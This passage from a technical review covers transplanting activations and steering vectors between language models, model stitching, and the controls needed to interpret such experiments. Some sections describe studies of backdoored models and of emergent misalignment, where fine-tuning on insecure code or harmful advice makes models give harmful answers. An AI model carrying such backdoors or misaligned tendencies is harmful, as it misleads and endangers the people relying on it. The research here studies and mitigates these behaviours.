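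### Joining the first half of one model to the second half of another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that models of different sizes can still use each other's states on ordinary text. Model stitching runs the early layers of one model, maps the states at every token, and feeds them into the later layers of another. They fitted affine maps in both directions between two sizes of each model family (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma-2) and measured the loss on web text. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8.

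| Early layers → late layers | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium → Small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Pythia-70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

All six combinations predict text reasonably well, although only the first does about as well as the weaker of its two models. The late layers of GPT-2 Medium can evidently use GPT-2 Small's states. The Pythia combinations perform worst of the three families, but they still function.

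Several differences could explain why Zhang and Xin saw a collapse. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to states at full length, included an offset, and chose the receiving layer by how strongly its activations correlated with the donor's. They also used a less sensitive measure, loss. A rise in loss from 3.14 to 3.99 means that the model gives the right next token less than half the probability it did before, on a geometric average. Such a model can still write passable text, but it could easily lose a weak ability to answer questions in several steps.

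### Between families, one success in three

Cárdenas Piepereit tested transfer between models from different families in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. A small neural network mapped a state representing a whole question from the middle of one model to the middle of another. To test the map alone, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether each mapped state for 20 new questions was closest to the receiver's own state for the same question. It was 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs (Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B), compared with 5% for guessing. For a fourth pair, from Qwen2 to the encoder of FLAN-T5, the map did no better than guessing.

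For the transplant, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its state at the last token after a middle layer with the mapped state. The receiver then generated 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit fed this text back into the receiver and checked whether the resulting state was closest to the donor's question, out of the same 20. In the control, the mapped state came from a wrong question. Each pair had 30 trials, from ten questions with three random seeds each.

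| Donor → receiver | Right question's state | Wrong question's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result comes from seven successful trials out of 30, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. That value was calculated as if the trials were independent, but three trials shared each question, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Even in the successful trials, Phi-3 usually didn't answer the donor's question. After receiving the state for "How many wheels does a standard bicycle have?", it wrote about the number of legs animals have. Something about the topic, or about counting, seems to have transferred.

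The two failures are hard to interpret because neither experiment measured how well the same patch works within a single model. Nobody knows whether Mistral's own state for a question, inserted after "Answer:" at one layer, would have made it write about that question. Zhou and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. When they patched a single layer at the last token of the prompt, even the receiving model's own state had almost no effect, so they switched to patching many layers at the country's name. The Mistral transfer may therefore have failed because the patch was weak, not because the models were incompatible.

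Other explanations are possible. Mistral-7B is larger than Phi-3-mini, and it is a base model, while this version of Phi-3-mini was tuned to follow instructions. The middle layer may also have been the wrong place to insert the state.

Transfer between families works much better at the end of the network. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, ran all of Qwen2.5-7B, applied an affine map to its final states, and used the output matrix of Llama-3-8B to choose the tokens. The combination answered 68% to 70% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, about the same as Qwen alone (70%) and better than Llama alone (58%). With the models' roles reversed, accuracy was 48% to 58%. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.90) with how similarly the two models split text into tokens.

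Here the donor has already computed the answer, and the receiver only converts it into words. Gorbett and Jana got zero accuracy when they mapped states from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model, and they conclude that only the last one or two layers are compatible. But they describe decoding these states with the receiver's output head. If the states skipped the receiver's later layers, the receiver's own middle-layer states would probably have failed this test too.

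### Moving a direction instead of a state

A direction is easier to move than a whole state. Suppose the map is affine, $f(h)=Wh+b$. A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two states, so the offset $b$ cancels:

$$f(h+\delta)-f(h)=W\delta .$$

Steering also keeps the receiver's own state and only adds a vector to it, so errors in the map do less damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that probes, which read a property from a state, need a different transfer rule from steering vectors. If $M$ is the linear part of the map from the receiver back to the donor, a probe $w$ that works on the donor becomes $M^{\top}w$ on the receiver. The two rules give the same vector when the map is a rotation, but not in general.

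*VERS* (2026) shows that directions can transfer much better than states between models in the Qwen3 family. A direction found in the 1.7-billion-parameter model made larger models, up to 235 billion parameters, write fewer tokens and fewer paragraphs of doubt. *VERS* also tested a system that describes the small model's states in words and rebuilds them from the description. The system kept 63% of the variance in the small model's states but only 33% to 39% in states mapped from two larger models.

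The most systematic test across families is by Murphy and Brostow, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They gave each word a vector at a chosen layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. If $u_t$ is the output weight vector for word $t$, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final state, the vector is

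$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t .$$

Researchers fitted a rotation between two models' vectors on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for 56 directed pairs from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They scored each rotated vector by whether it had the same side effects as the receiving model's own vector. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each test word, they correlated the shifts that the two vectors caused in 2,499 other words. The correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map scored 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words scored about zero.

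This is good evidence that a rotation captures most of what any linear map can capture between real model families. A linear map fitted on the output weights alone scored 0.68 at both depths, so part of the agreement comes from those weights. The vectors describe how to push a model towards a word but not how the model decides which word is right, so they bear only indirectly on whether two models share a circuit for a task.

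### Mapped directions that change behaviour

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) tested mapped steering vectors on two safety tasks in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models: removing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) and making a model refuse harmful requests. They report that the mapped vectors changed the outputs as intended, and that vectors from a smaller model could correct a larger one.

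A change in behavior that an intervention was meant to produce can have other causes, as Syed (2026) found in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed trained four models from different families on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before this training from the average after it. Subtracting the resulting direction at the final layer removed code from between 21 and 51 of 115 responses. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing, except in one of several runs on Gemma.

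Syed then mapped the directions between models. Six of the 12 pairs still showed a clear drop, of 13 to 46 responses. Qwen's mapped direction produced a drop of 46 in Llama, nearly as large as the drop from Llama's own direction (51). But in all six pairs, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect of the mapped one.

A likely reason is that the mapped vectors were very long. Random vectors barely affected Llama when they were as long as its own direction, but affected it a lot when they were as long as Qwen's mapped direction. A large enough push in any direction may stop a model from writing code just by disrupting it. The transfers that Oozeer and colleagues report would be more convincing if random vectors of the same length did not produce them.

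### Features carried between sizes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains thousands of directions, and Chen and colleagues moved all of them at once. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's SAE, and mapped the result back. Since both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a new SAE for the larger model. When transferred from Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the SAE left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, which is better than chance but worse than an SAE trained on the 9B model. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because the transferred features can only span as many dimensions as the smaller model has. In the Pythia pair, starting from a transferred SAE reduced the computation needed for training by 30% to 50%.

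Some features transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution to the next token in both models and correlated the two estimates. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 Small also switched off a head in GPT-2 Medium but, oddly, switched another head on.

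Steering was just as uneven. Vectors that make Gemma-2 reply in a particular language worked well after mapping for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. A single transfer score averaged over languages can therefore be misleading, even for two models from one family.

### Exchanging heads between fine-tuned copies

Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same weights and therefore the same coordinates, so researchers can move activations between them without mapping them to new coordinates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All three also began giving harmful answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

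When 368 attention heads in each copy were ranked by how far each one moved the base model towards misaligned answers, three heads were in the top five of all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the base model reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, 51% to 13% in the financial one and 42% to 11% in the sports one. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

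Then they exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. They measured $S$, how much a model prefers a misaligned response to an aligned one, and calculated

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{donor's heads}}-S_{\text{base's heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{base's heads}}}.$$

A recovery of 1 means another copy's heads had the same effect as the model's own. Average recovery in the six exchanges ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, and reinserting a model's own outputs gave exactly 1. So the heads were largely interchangeable, at least on the nine prompts tested. All the responses came from the medical copy, which may have favoured that copy. Haseeb and Tahir also had a fourth copy, trained on harmless medical advice. Using it as a donor would have shown whether the effect depends on misaligned training or comes from any fine-tuning.

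*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) similarly moved whole states, using Show-o2, a model that handles both text and images. The researchers copied the states for one key word, at every layer, from three versions fine-tuned on a set of 56 short stories into the original model. The original model gave 41 correct answers on its own, and 47, 47 and 49 with the states from the three versions.

We would expect these results when the coordinates already match, and they show that activations from a separately trained copy can work as replacements. Because all the copies inherited their heads, the results can't show whether independently trained models would develop the same ones.

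### Why the outcomes differ

| Study | Map | What they inserted | Task and score | Result | Ceiling or reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | rotation | whole states at one token, many layers | facts; donor's answer becomes more likely | 66–85% | 76–98% (receiver's own state) |
| Zhang and Xin | linear | whole states across the prompt, one layer | multi-step questions; right answer appears | 0.3–0.8% | 8.8% (own states reinserted) |
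| Chen and colleagues | affine | whole states at every token, one layer | ordinary text; loss | 3.08 (GPT-2 Small → Medium) | 2.77 (receiver alone) |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | neural network | one whole state, one layer | free writing; text matches donor's question | 23%, 0%, 0% | none |
| Gorbett and Jana | affine | final states | multiple choice; accuracy | 68–70% (Qwen → Llama) | 70% (donor alone) |
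| Murphy and Brostow | rotation | one direction | pushing towards a word; side effects match | 0.72–0.78 | 1 (receiver's own vector) |
| Syed | linear | one direction | unwanted code; fewer responses out of 115 | 13–46 in six of 12 pairs | 21–51 (models' own directions) |
| Haseeb and Tahir | none | outputs of three heads | preference for misaligned answers; recovery | 0.59–1.19 | 1 (own heads) |

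The amount of activation replaced explains the results better than how closely the models are related. The worst failure was between two sizes of Pythia, while Qwen2 and Phi-3, which come from different companies, had a small success. Zhou and colleagues changed the states at only one word of the prompt. Zhang and Xin replaced the states across the prompt, so errors in the map affected everything the later layers received. Among studies that replaced whole states throughout the prompt, the scores also differ in how sensitive they are to damage, since average loss can rise moderately even when the model stops giving correct answers.

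The contrast between the results of Zhou and colleagues and those of Zhang and Xin also depends on how success is scored. A transplant can raise the probability of the right answer without making the model write it, which counts as a success if the score is based on probability but a failure if it is based on the written answer. Using both scores on both pairs of models would show how much of the contrast is due to the scoring.

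The choice of layers could also matter. Most of these maps connect one donor layer to one receiver layer. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that predicting each receiver layer from a single donor layer matched states less accurately than predicting it from many donor layers together. If one model does in three layers what another does in one, a map between single layers will miss part of the state even when the information is present in other layers.

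None of these studies both replaced a model's whole middle-layer states with those of a model from another family and measured the effect the receiver's own states could have in the same position. That missing comparison is the largest gap and the one that matters most for this question. Zhou and colleagues' protocol would be a good starting point, with Llama as the donor, Gemma or Qwen as the receiver, a rotated state from a third country as the control, and a score that requires the answer to change.

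## What a transplant can and cannot prove

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment, and a rotated Llama state for "France" made Gemma answer "Paris" instead of "Rome". This would show that the rotated state carried information that Gemma's later layers could use at the point where it was inserted. It wouldn't show that the two models work out which country a prompt is about in the same way, or that they use that information in the same way afterwards.

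To see why, split each model at the patched layer into an early part $E$ and a late part $L$. For a prompt $x$, the donor normally computes $L_A(E_A(x))$ and the receiver computes $L_B(E_B(x))$. If the transplant replaces the whole state, the joined model computes

$$L_B\big(f(E_A(x))\big),$$

where $f$ is the alignment map. The donor's late part never runs, so the result can't be evidence about it. The donor's early part matters only through the state it produces, and many different computations could produce the same state.

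A failed transplant is just as hard to interpret. If Gemma had kept answering "Rome", the reason could have been that the two models represent or use countries differently. But the researcher could also have fitted the map badly, chosen the wrong layer or token, or inserted a vector that had the wrong length or was unlike any state Gemma produces itself.

### Two models that use different cues

Suppose two image classifiers are trained on a set of pictures in which every picture in class 1 is a red square and every picture in class 2 is a blue circle. The donor learns to classify by colour, and the receiver learns to classify by shape.

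Let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let $s$ be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. At a middle layer, the donor's state is $(c,0)$, and its late layers output "class 1" if the first number is positive. The receiver's state is $(0,s)$, and its late layers use the second number instead. A researcher fits a map on the training pictures and gets the rotation that carries $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so the receiver's late layers get $(0,c)$. Since $c=s$ on every training picture, the joined model classifies all of them correctly.

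| Picture | Donor | Receiver | Joined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square (in training) | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| Blue circle (in training) | class 2 | class 2 | class 2 |
| Red circle | class 1 | class 2 | class 1 |
| Blue square | class 2 | class 1 | class 2 |

The joined model disagrees with the receiver on every red circle and blue square. Testing on more red squares and blue circles would never reveal this. Restricting the map wouldn't help either, because it is already a pure rotation.

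Tests on pictures with conflicting cues can still mislead if the donor carries information that it doesn't use. Suppose the donor's state is $(c,s)$, but its late layers still read only the first number. A map fitted on all four kinds of picture can pass $s$ to the receiver, and the joined model will match the receiver on every picture, even though the donor sorts by colour. A transplant in the other direction would expose the difference, because putting the receiver's shape information on the donor's second axis won't change the donor's answers.

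The same thing can happen with text. If the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural in every test sentence, a donor that tracks the nearest noun will work perfectly in a receiver that tracks the subject. Schiffman used prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", which distinguish the two computations.

### Model stitching in image networks

Much of the evidence on how to interpret joined models comes from image classifiers. In *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) replaced the early layers of AlexNet with those of other networks. AlexNet's own error rate was 43%, and with no map between the two halves, the joined networks' error was above 99%. They then trained a linear "stitching layer" between the halves and kept all the other weights fixed. When the early layers came from a network trained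 on the same photographs as AlexNet, the error was 43% to 46% at the first four joining points and 50% at the fifth. When they came from a network trained to recognise places, it rose from 43% at the first point to 65% at the fifth.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure of similarity. If $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed maps and $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the task, the stitching penalty is

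$$\min_{f\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(L_B\circ f\circ E_A)-\mathcal L(L_B\circ E_B),$$

which is how much worse the receiver does with the donor's early layers than with its own. The map learns from the right answers to the task. Nothing requires it to reproduce the receiver's normal states.

Stitching together two networks trained from different seeds lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at any layer. Stitching a network trained on labelled images to one that had learned its features without labels lowered it by at most 5. In one such pair, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers, while the drop in accuracy never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better measure because it ignores features that don't affect the task, and they conclude that the networks have nearly equivalent representations.

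They also used an untrained network as the donor to check how much the map could do by itself. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. Insulla and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to measure unwanted learning by the map.

However, some of their other results suggest that the penalty can be low even when the two networks were trained on different tasks. They trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that even late layers of one small network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. A successful join at matching depths is therefore weak evidence that two models go through the same stages at those depths.

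### Joining networks that do different tasks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can join networks that use entirely different information. In their first experiment, which was much like the colour-and-shape example, they trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on backgrounds of random colours, and another to recognise the background colour while ignoring the digit. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, and trained the map between them on pictures in which each digit always had its own background colour. At every joining point, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

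The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a donor on plain patches of colour and joined it to a network trained only on grey digits. They trained and tested the map on colour patches, so that data contained no digits. They even replaced the donor with random vectors, grouped into clusters that stood for classes.

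| Donor | Receiver | Inputs to the joined model | Its accuracy | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | Colour patches | 100% at every point | 99% |
| Photographs | Birdsong | Ten kinds of photograph | 15% at the first point, 88% at the last | 78% |
| Random clusters | Photographs | Random clusters | 4–5% at the first two points, 97–100% at the rest | 76% |

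Another test used a digit-recognition network, cut in two and rejoined with a map trained to make it label each digit as the next one. This worked well, especially at later layers, so the rejoined network labelled a 7 as an 8. The original network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart, yet by the usual standard the two representations were compatible.

Smith and colleagues think these joins succeed because the donor's states form well-separated clusters. The map only has to send each cluster to some state that makes the receiver give the required answer, whatever the cluster stands for. When they made the random clusters more diffuse, accuracy fell. Their account also explains why an untrained donor isn't a sufficient control. It fails because its states don't separate the classes well, but a trained donor that separates them by the wrong cue will pass.

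The results from just before the receiver's last layer are less surprising than they look, because the map and that layer together form a linear classifier. A linear classifier should be able to tell ten kinds of photograph apart using features from a network trained on photographs. At the first joining point, where most of the birdsong network still had to run, accuracy was only 15%. The colour patches are harder to dismiss because they worked at every joining point.

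The critique applies most strongly to maps trained on the answers to the test task, especially when there are only a few possible answers. It applies less to Zhou and colleagues' transplants between languages, because they fitted their rotation on translated sentences, from which it could not learn which capital to produce.

### Training on inputs the donor can't tell apart

In the simplest version of the colour-and-shape example, the donor has the same state for red squares and red circles, but the receiver gives them different answers, so no map from the donor's state can reproduce both answers. A researcher who trained the map on both shapes would therefore discover that the models use different cues.

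Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate such inputs automatically. For each training image $x$, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until they have an image $x'$ whose state in the donor is almost the same:

$$\frac{\lVert E_A(x')-E_A(x)\rVert}{\lVert E_A(x)\rVert}\le\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They then train the map to make the joined network respond to $x'$ as the receiver does, and test it on ordinary images. Training on the original label of $x$ wouldn't work, because the donor barely distinguishes $x'$ from $x$, and the map could succeed without any information about how the receiver responds to $x'$.

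They joined one image classifier, the receiver, to several donors, including another seed of the classifier and a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels planted in its training images. With ordinary stitching, even the planted-pixel donor agreed closely with the receiver when joined at deep layers. With the generated images, its agreement quickly fell to chance, while the other donors lost agreement more gradually. The generated images also made the map much less likely to exploit planted pixels that neither network had seen.

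Nobody knows how similar these networks are, so the new scores can only be checked against intuition. The scores may be too low for some pairs, because two networks could use the same cues on ordinary images but respond differently to images made from noise. The scores were in fact highest between networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Testing language models would require a different way to generate inputs, because one token can't be changed gradually into another. A researcher could search for pairs of prompts that the donor represents almost identically, and check whether the receiver treats them alike.

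### Exchanging only the part that matters

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole state and tests only one direction. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, changed both. The method learns one rotation for each model, along with an overall scale. The rotation rewrites the model's state so that its first $k$ numbers hold what the behaviour depends on and the remaining numbers hold everything else. To move information from A to B, Grant exchanges only the first $k$ numbers and leaves the rest of B's state in place. For models of equal width, the new state is

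$$h_B^{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\big),$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the scaled rotations and $D$ keeps the first $k$ numbers and sets the others to zero.

Training adjusts both rotations so that the receiver continues as the donor would have from its own state. It uses exchanges from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs within each model. The exchanges within a model help keep irrelevant information out of the first $k$ numbers. The final score is the accuracy in the worst-performing direction of exchange. The method also scales better than stitching, since comparing $n$ models takes $n$ rotations instead of $n(n-1)$ maps.

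Grant tested the method on small networks that learned to count. Each network read 1 to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. The method could exchange counts between two recurrent networks with different seeds using as few as four dimensions. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-two map, so it underestimated how much of the state the behaviour depends on. One reason is that a stitching map overwrites the whole state, so it only needs to produce one workable state for each count. It can also rely on directions that the donor carries but doesn't use, as with shape in one version of the colour-and-shape example.

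The method also found differences between networks trained on related tasks. Some networks were trained to give the count modulo 4 or round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant could swap a number variable between inputs within each of these networks, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, apparently because the networks encoded numbers differently.

The hidden states of a recurrent network and a small transformer were fairly similar as measured by CKA, but exchanging states between them mostly failed. Grant explains this with earlier findings that the recurrent network keeps a running count in its state, while the transformer recomputes the count at each step from the earlier tokens. Changing the transformer's state at one position therefore doesn't change the count it uses later. But two transformers that both recompute the count would fail the same test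 despite using the same method. To interpret the failure, we need to know whether an exchange at that position works within the transformer itself.

Transplants can work in both directions even when two networks use different cues, if those cues always agree in the test pictures. For example, if every picture is a red square or a blue circle, transplanting the class variable between the colour network and the shape network can work perfectly both ways. The researcher still has to include pictures in which the cues conflict, such as red circles.

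### Heads that matter but don't transfer an operation

Researchers often say that an attention head performs an operation because removing the head damages the behaviour, the operation can be decoded from the head's output, and restoring that output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether moving such a head's output into another prompt also transfers the operation. If a head that matters for addition selects addition, moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Each transfer took place within a single model, so a failure could not be due to a poor alignment map between models.

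The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, removing the five most important heads for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other prompts. Restoring the leading head's output over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

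When Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head seems to have carried general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. Without the control, the first result could easily have been mistaken for a successful transfer.

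The fuller evidence table lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, with restoration over the prompt repairing at least 70% of the damage. None transferred the operation. Some had almost no effect, and others had effects that the controls matched. The full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

These failures would mean little if the method could never detect a transfer, so Quirke tried it on states that should transfer. When a Qwen prompt left the task open, adding a vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention did override an explicit instruction, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 33% for the best random control. That result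 came from one of three seeds, and the other two had no compact state to move. The method can detect some transferable states, but nobody has shown that it would detect one in the attention heads of a large model whose prompt states a different operation.

If a head's output can't switch its own model from subtraction to addition, its failure to do so in another model is no evidence that the two models subtract or add differently. And if two models each have a head that passes the first three tests, that doesn't show that either head holds an operation the other model could use.

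### Failures caused by the map

The same pair of models can pass or fail depending on how a researcher trains the map. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fed the output of the early layers of one vision model, DINOv2, into the later layers of another, SigLIP2. When they joined the models after layer 2 and trained the map directly on the task, accuracy was 25%. Accuracy rose to 52% when they first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the task. With the join after layer 22, direct training reached 69%. Someone who had tried only direct training at layer 2 might have concluded that the two models were incompatible.

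They also found that the receiver's final features could have large errors even when the states closely matched at the joining layer, because the later layers amplify small mismatches. This could explain why Zhang and Xin's transplants between Pythia models failed even though the mapped states closely matched the receiver's.

A map can also make a successful transplant misleading by adding computing power of its own. Smith and colleagues found that a network became more accurate when they cut it in two and rejoined the parts with a trained map. Mai and colleagues therefore put the same trainable map inside each of the original models as a control. Their joined models still outperformed these controls, so the extra map doesn't fully explain the gain.

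A map can also work on the values used to fit it but fail on new ones. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) studied six groups of small Qwen models. Each group had learned to do arithmetic with 17 possible values by passing vectors between its members. Marincat inserted one group's vectors into another, using maps fitted on nine of the values and tested on the other eight. A group's own vectors always worked when reinserted. Between groups that started from different random weights, rotations carried the nine fitted values to new positions in the chain with an average accuracy of 99.8%. On the eight new values, accuracy averaged only 36% for rotations, 20% for linear maps and 10% for small neural networks, compared with about 6% for guessing.

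Without the test on new values, the rotations would have looked successful. But the poor results on those values don't prove that the groups use unrelated codes. Nine values may not be enough to determine a rotation in 896 dimensions, so the fit could have missed a correct one. Vectors worked perfectly in both directions without a map in only one pair of groups, and both groups in that pair had started from the same random weights.

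### Choosing the controls

A transplant at one site can't show whether two models have the same sequence of steps. To test this, a researcher can compare what an early state does to a later one in each model. Take indirect object identification, with one site at the repeated name and another at the end of the prompt. In the donor, replace the early state with one from a prompt where the other name repeats, and record the change $\Delta_A$ at the later site. Then insert a mapped copy of that replacement state into the receiver, which is processing the same original prompt, and record the change $\Delta_B$. If the models share this step, we would expect

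$$\Delta_B\approx W\Delta_A,$$

where $W$ is the linear part of a separate map for the later site, fitted on unrelated text. Schiffman's carried operators predicted a similar change, but here the receiver's own layers have to produce it from a donor state. The two models could still get from the first site to the second by different routes. Adding sites in between would narrow down the possibilities.

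The table lists the main controls and the explanation that each one helps to rule out.

| Control | What the researcher does | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insertion | Reinserts the receiver's own state from the same prompt | The patching procedure itself changes the output |
| Within-model ceiling | Inserts the receiver's own state from a different prompt | The transplant failed because the patch is too weak or in the wrong place |
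| Shuffled donors | Inserts mapped states from the wrong prompts, including some that ask for the same operation | Any state from the donor would have the same effect |
| Random states of equal norm | Inserts random vectors as long as the mapped ones | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| Map fitted on other data | Fits the map on unrelated text and tests it on new values | The map has learned the answers to the test |
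| Restricted map | Allows only a rotation or a low-rank map, and also tries an untrained donor | The map does the computing |
| Conflicting cues | Tests inputs on which the likely cues disagree | The models use different cues that happened to agree |
| Both directions | Exchanges only the relevant part of the state, from A to B and from B to A | The receiver uses information that the donor carries but ignores |
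| Several sites in causal order | Checks whether changing an early state has the same effect on later states in both models | The states match at one point, but the steps between stages differ |

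## How to test whether architecture causes the difference

If a transplant between Llama and Gemma fails, and the controls rule out a bad map and a weak patch, the two models probably use different circuits. The result doesn't show why, because Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in training data, tokenizer, size and the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, as well as in architecture. Even OLMo and OLMoE, which have similar training data, have different tokenizers as well as different kinds of layers.

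Testing more released models doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and data, and points out that released models are not a representative sample of the possible combinations. Developers choose the combinations for commercial or research reasons. If developers who adopt a new kind of attention also tend to train on more code, the kind of attention and the amount of code will vary together however many models a researcher compares.

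### Architecture-specific optimisation as a causal claim

Architecture-specific optimisation means that training settles on a particular solution because the architecture makes it easier to learn or cheaper to run. Since the seed is random, an architecture $A$ trained on data $D$ yields a probability distribution over circuits $C$, which we can write $P_{A,D}(C)$. The claim implies that

$$P_{A_1,D}(C)\neq P_{A_2,D}(C)$$

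when the data and the rest of the training recipe stay the same. This inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because an architecture can affect the outcome in two ways.

A model's architecture may permit only one of the circuits being compared. For example, a one-layer transformer can't contain the usual induction circuit, no matter how it is trained, because the induction head has to read what a head in an earlier layer wrote.

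The architecture may instead permit several circuits, with training usually arriving at one of them. For example, transformers without position encoding can still compute a token's position, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), they can express as much as transformers with rotary position encoding (RoPE), but heads that attend by position develop more slowly in them because the gradients that would produce such heads are smaller at the start of training. A circuit that needs these heads is therefore possible in both designs but easier to learn with RoPE. Only this second kind of effect counts as architecture-specific optimisation.

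A researcher can test whether an architecture rules out a circuit or only makes training less likely to find it by installing the circuit, either by setting the weights by hand or by adding a training objective that rewards it. If the resulting model does the task, the architecture permits the circuit. The researcher then removes the extra objective and continues ordinary training. If the installed circuit remains and the loss is as low as usual, the architecture probably affects which circuit is easier to reach. If the model returns to its usual circuit, that circuit probably has a lower loss or needs smaller weights. A failed attempt to install the circuit is only weak evidence that the architecture rules it out, since suitable weights might exist that nobody found.

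### The clock and the pizza

The clearest small-scale case comes from modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms that the networks seemed to learn. Both start by placing each number $a$ on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that the network settles on during training.

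The clock algorithm adds the two angles, using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The model then gives each possible answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. This requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input.

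The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

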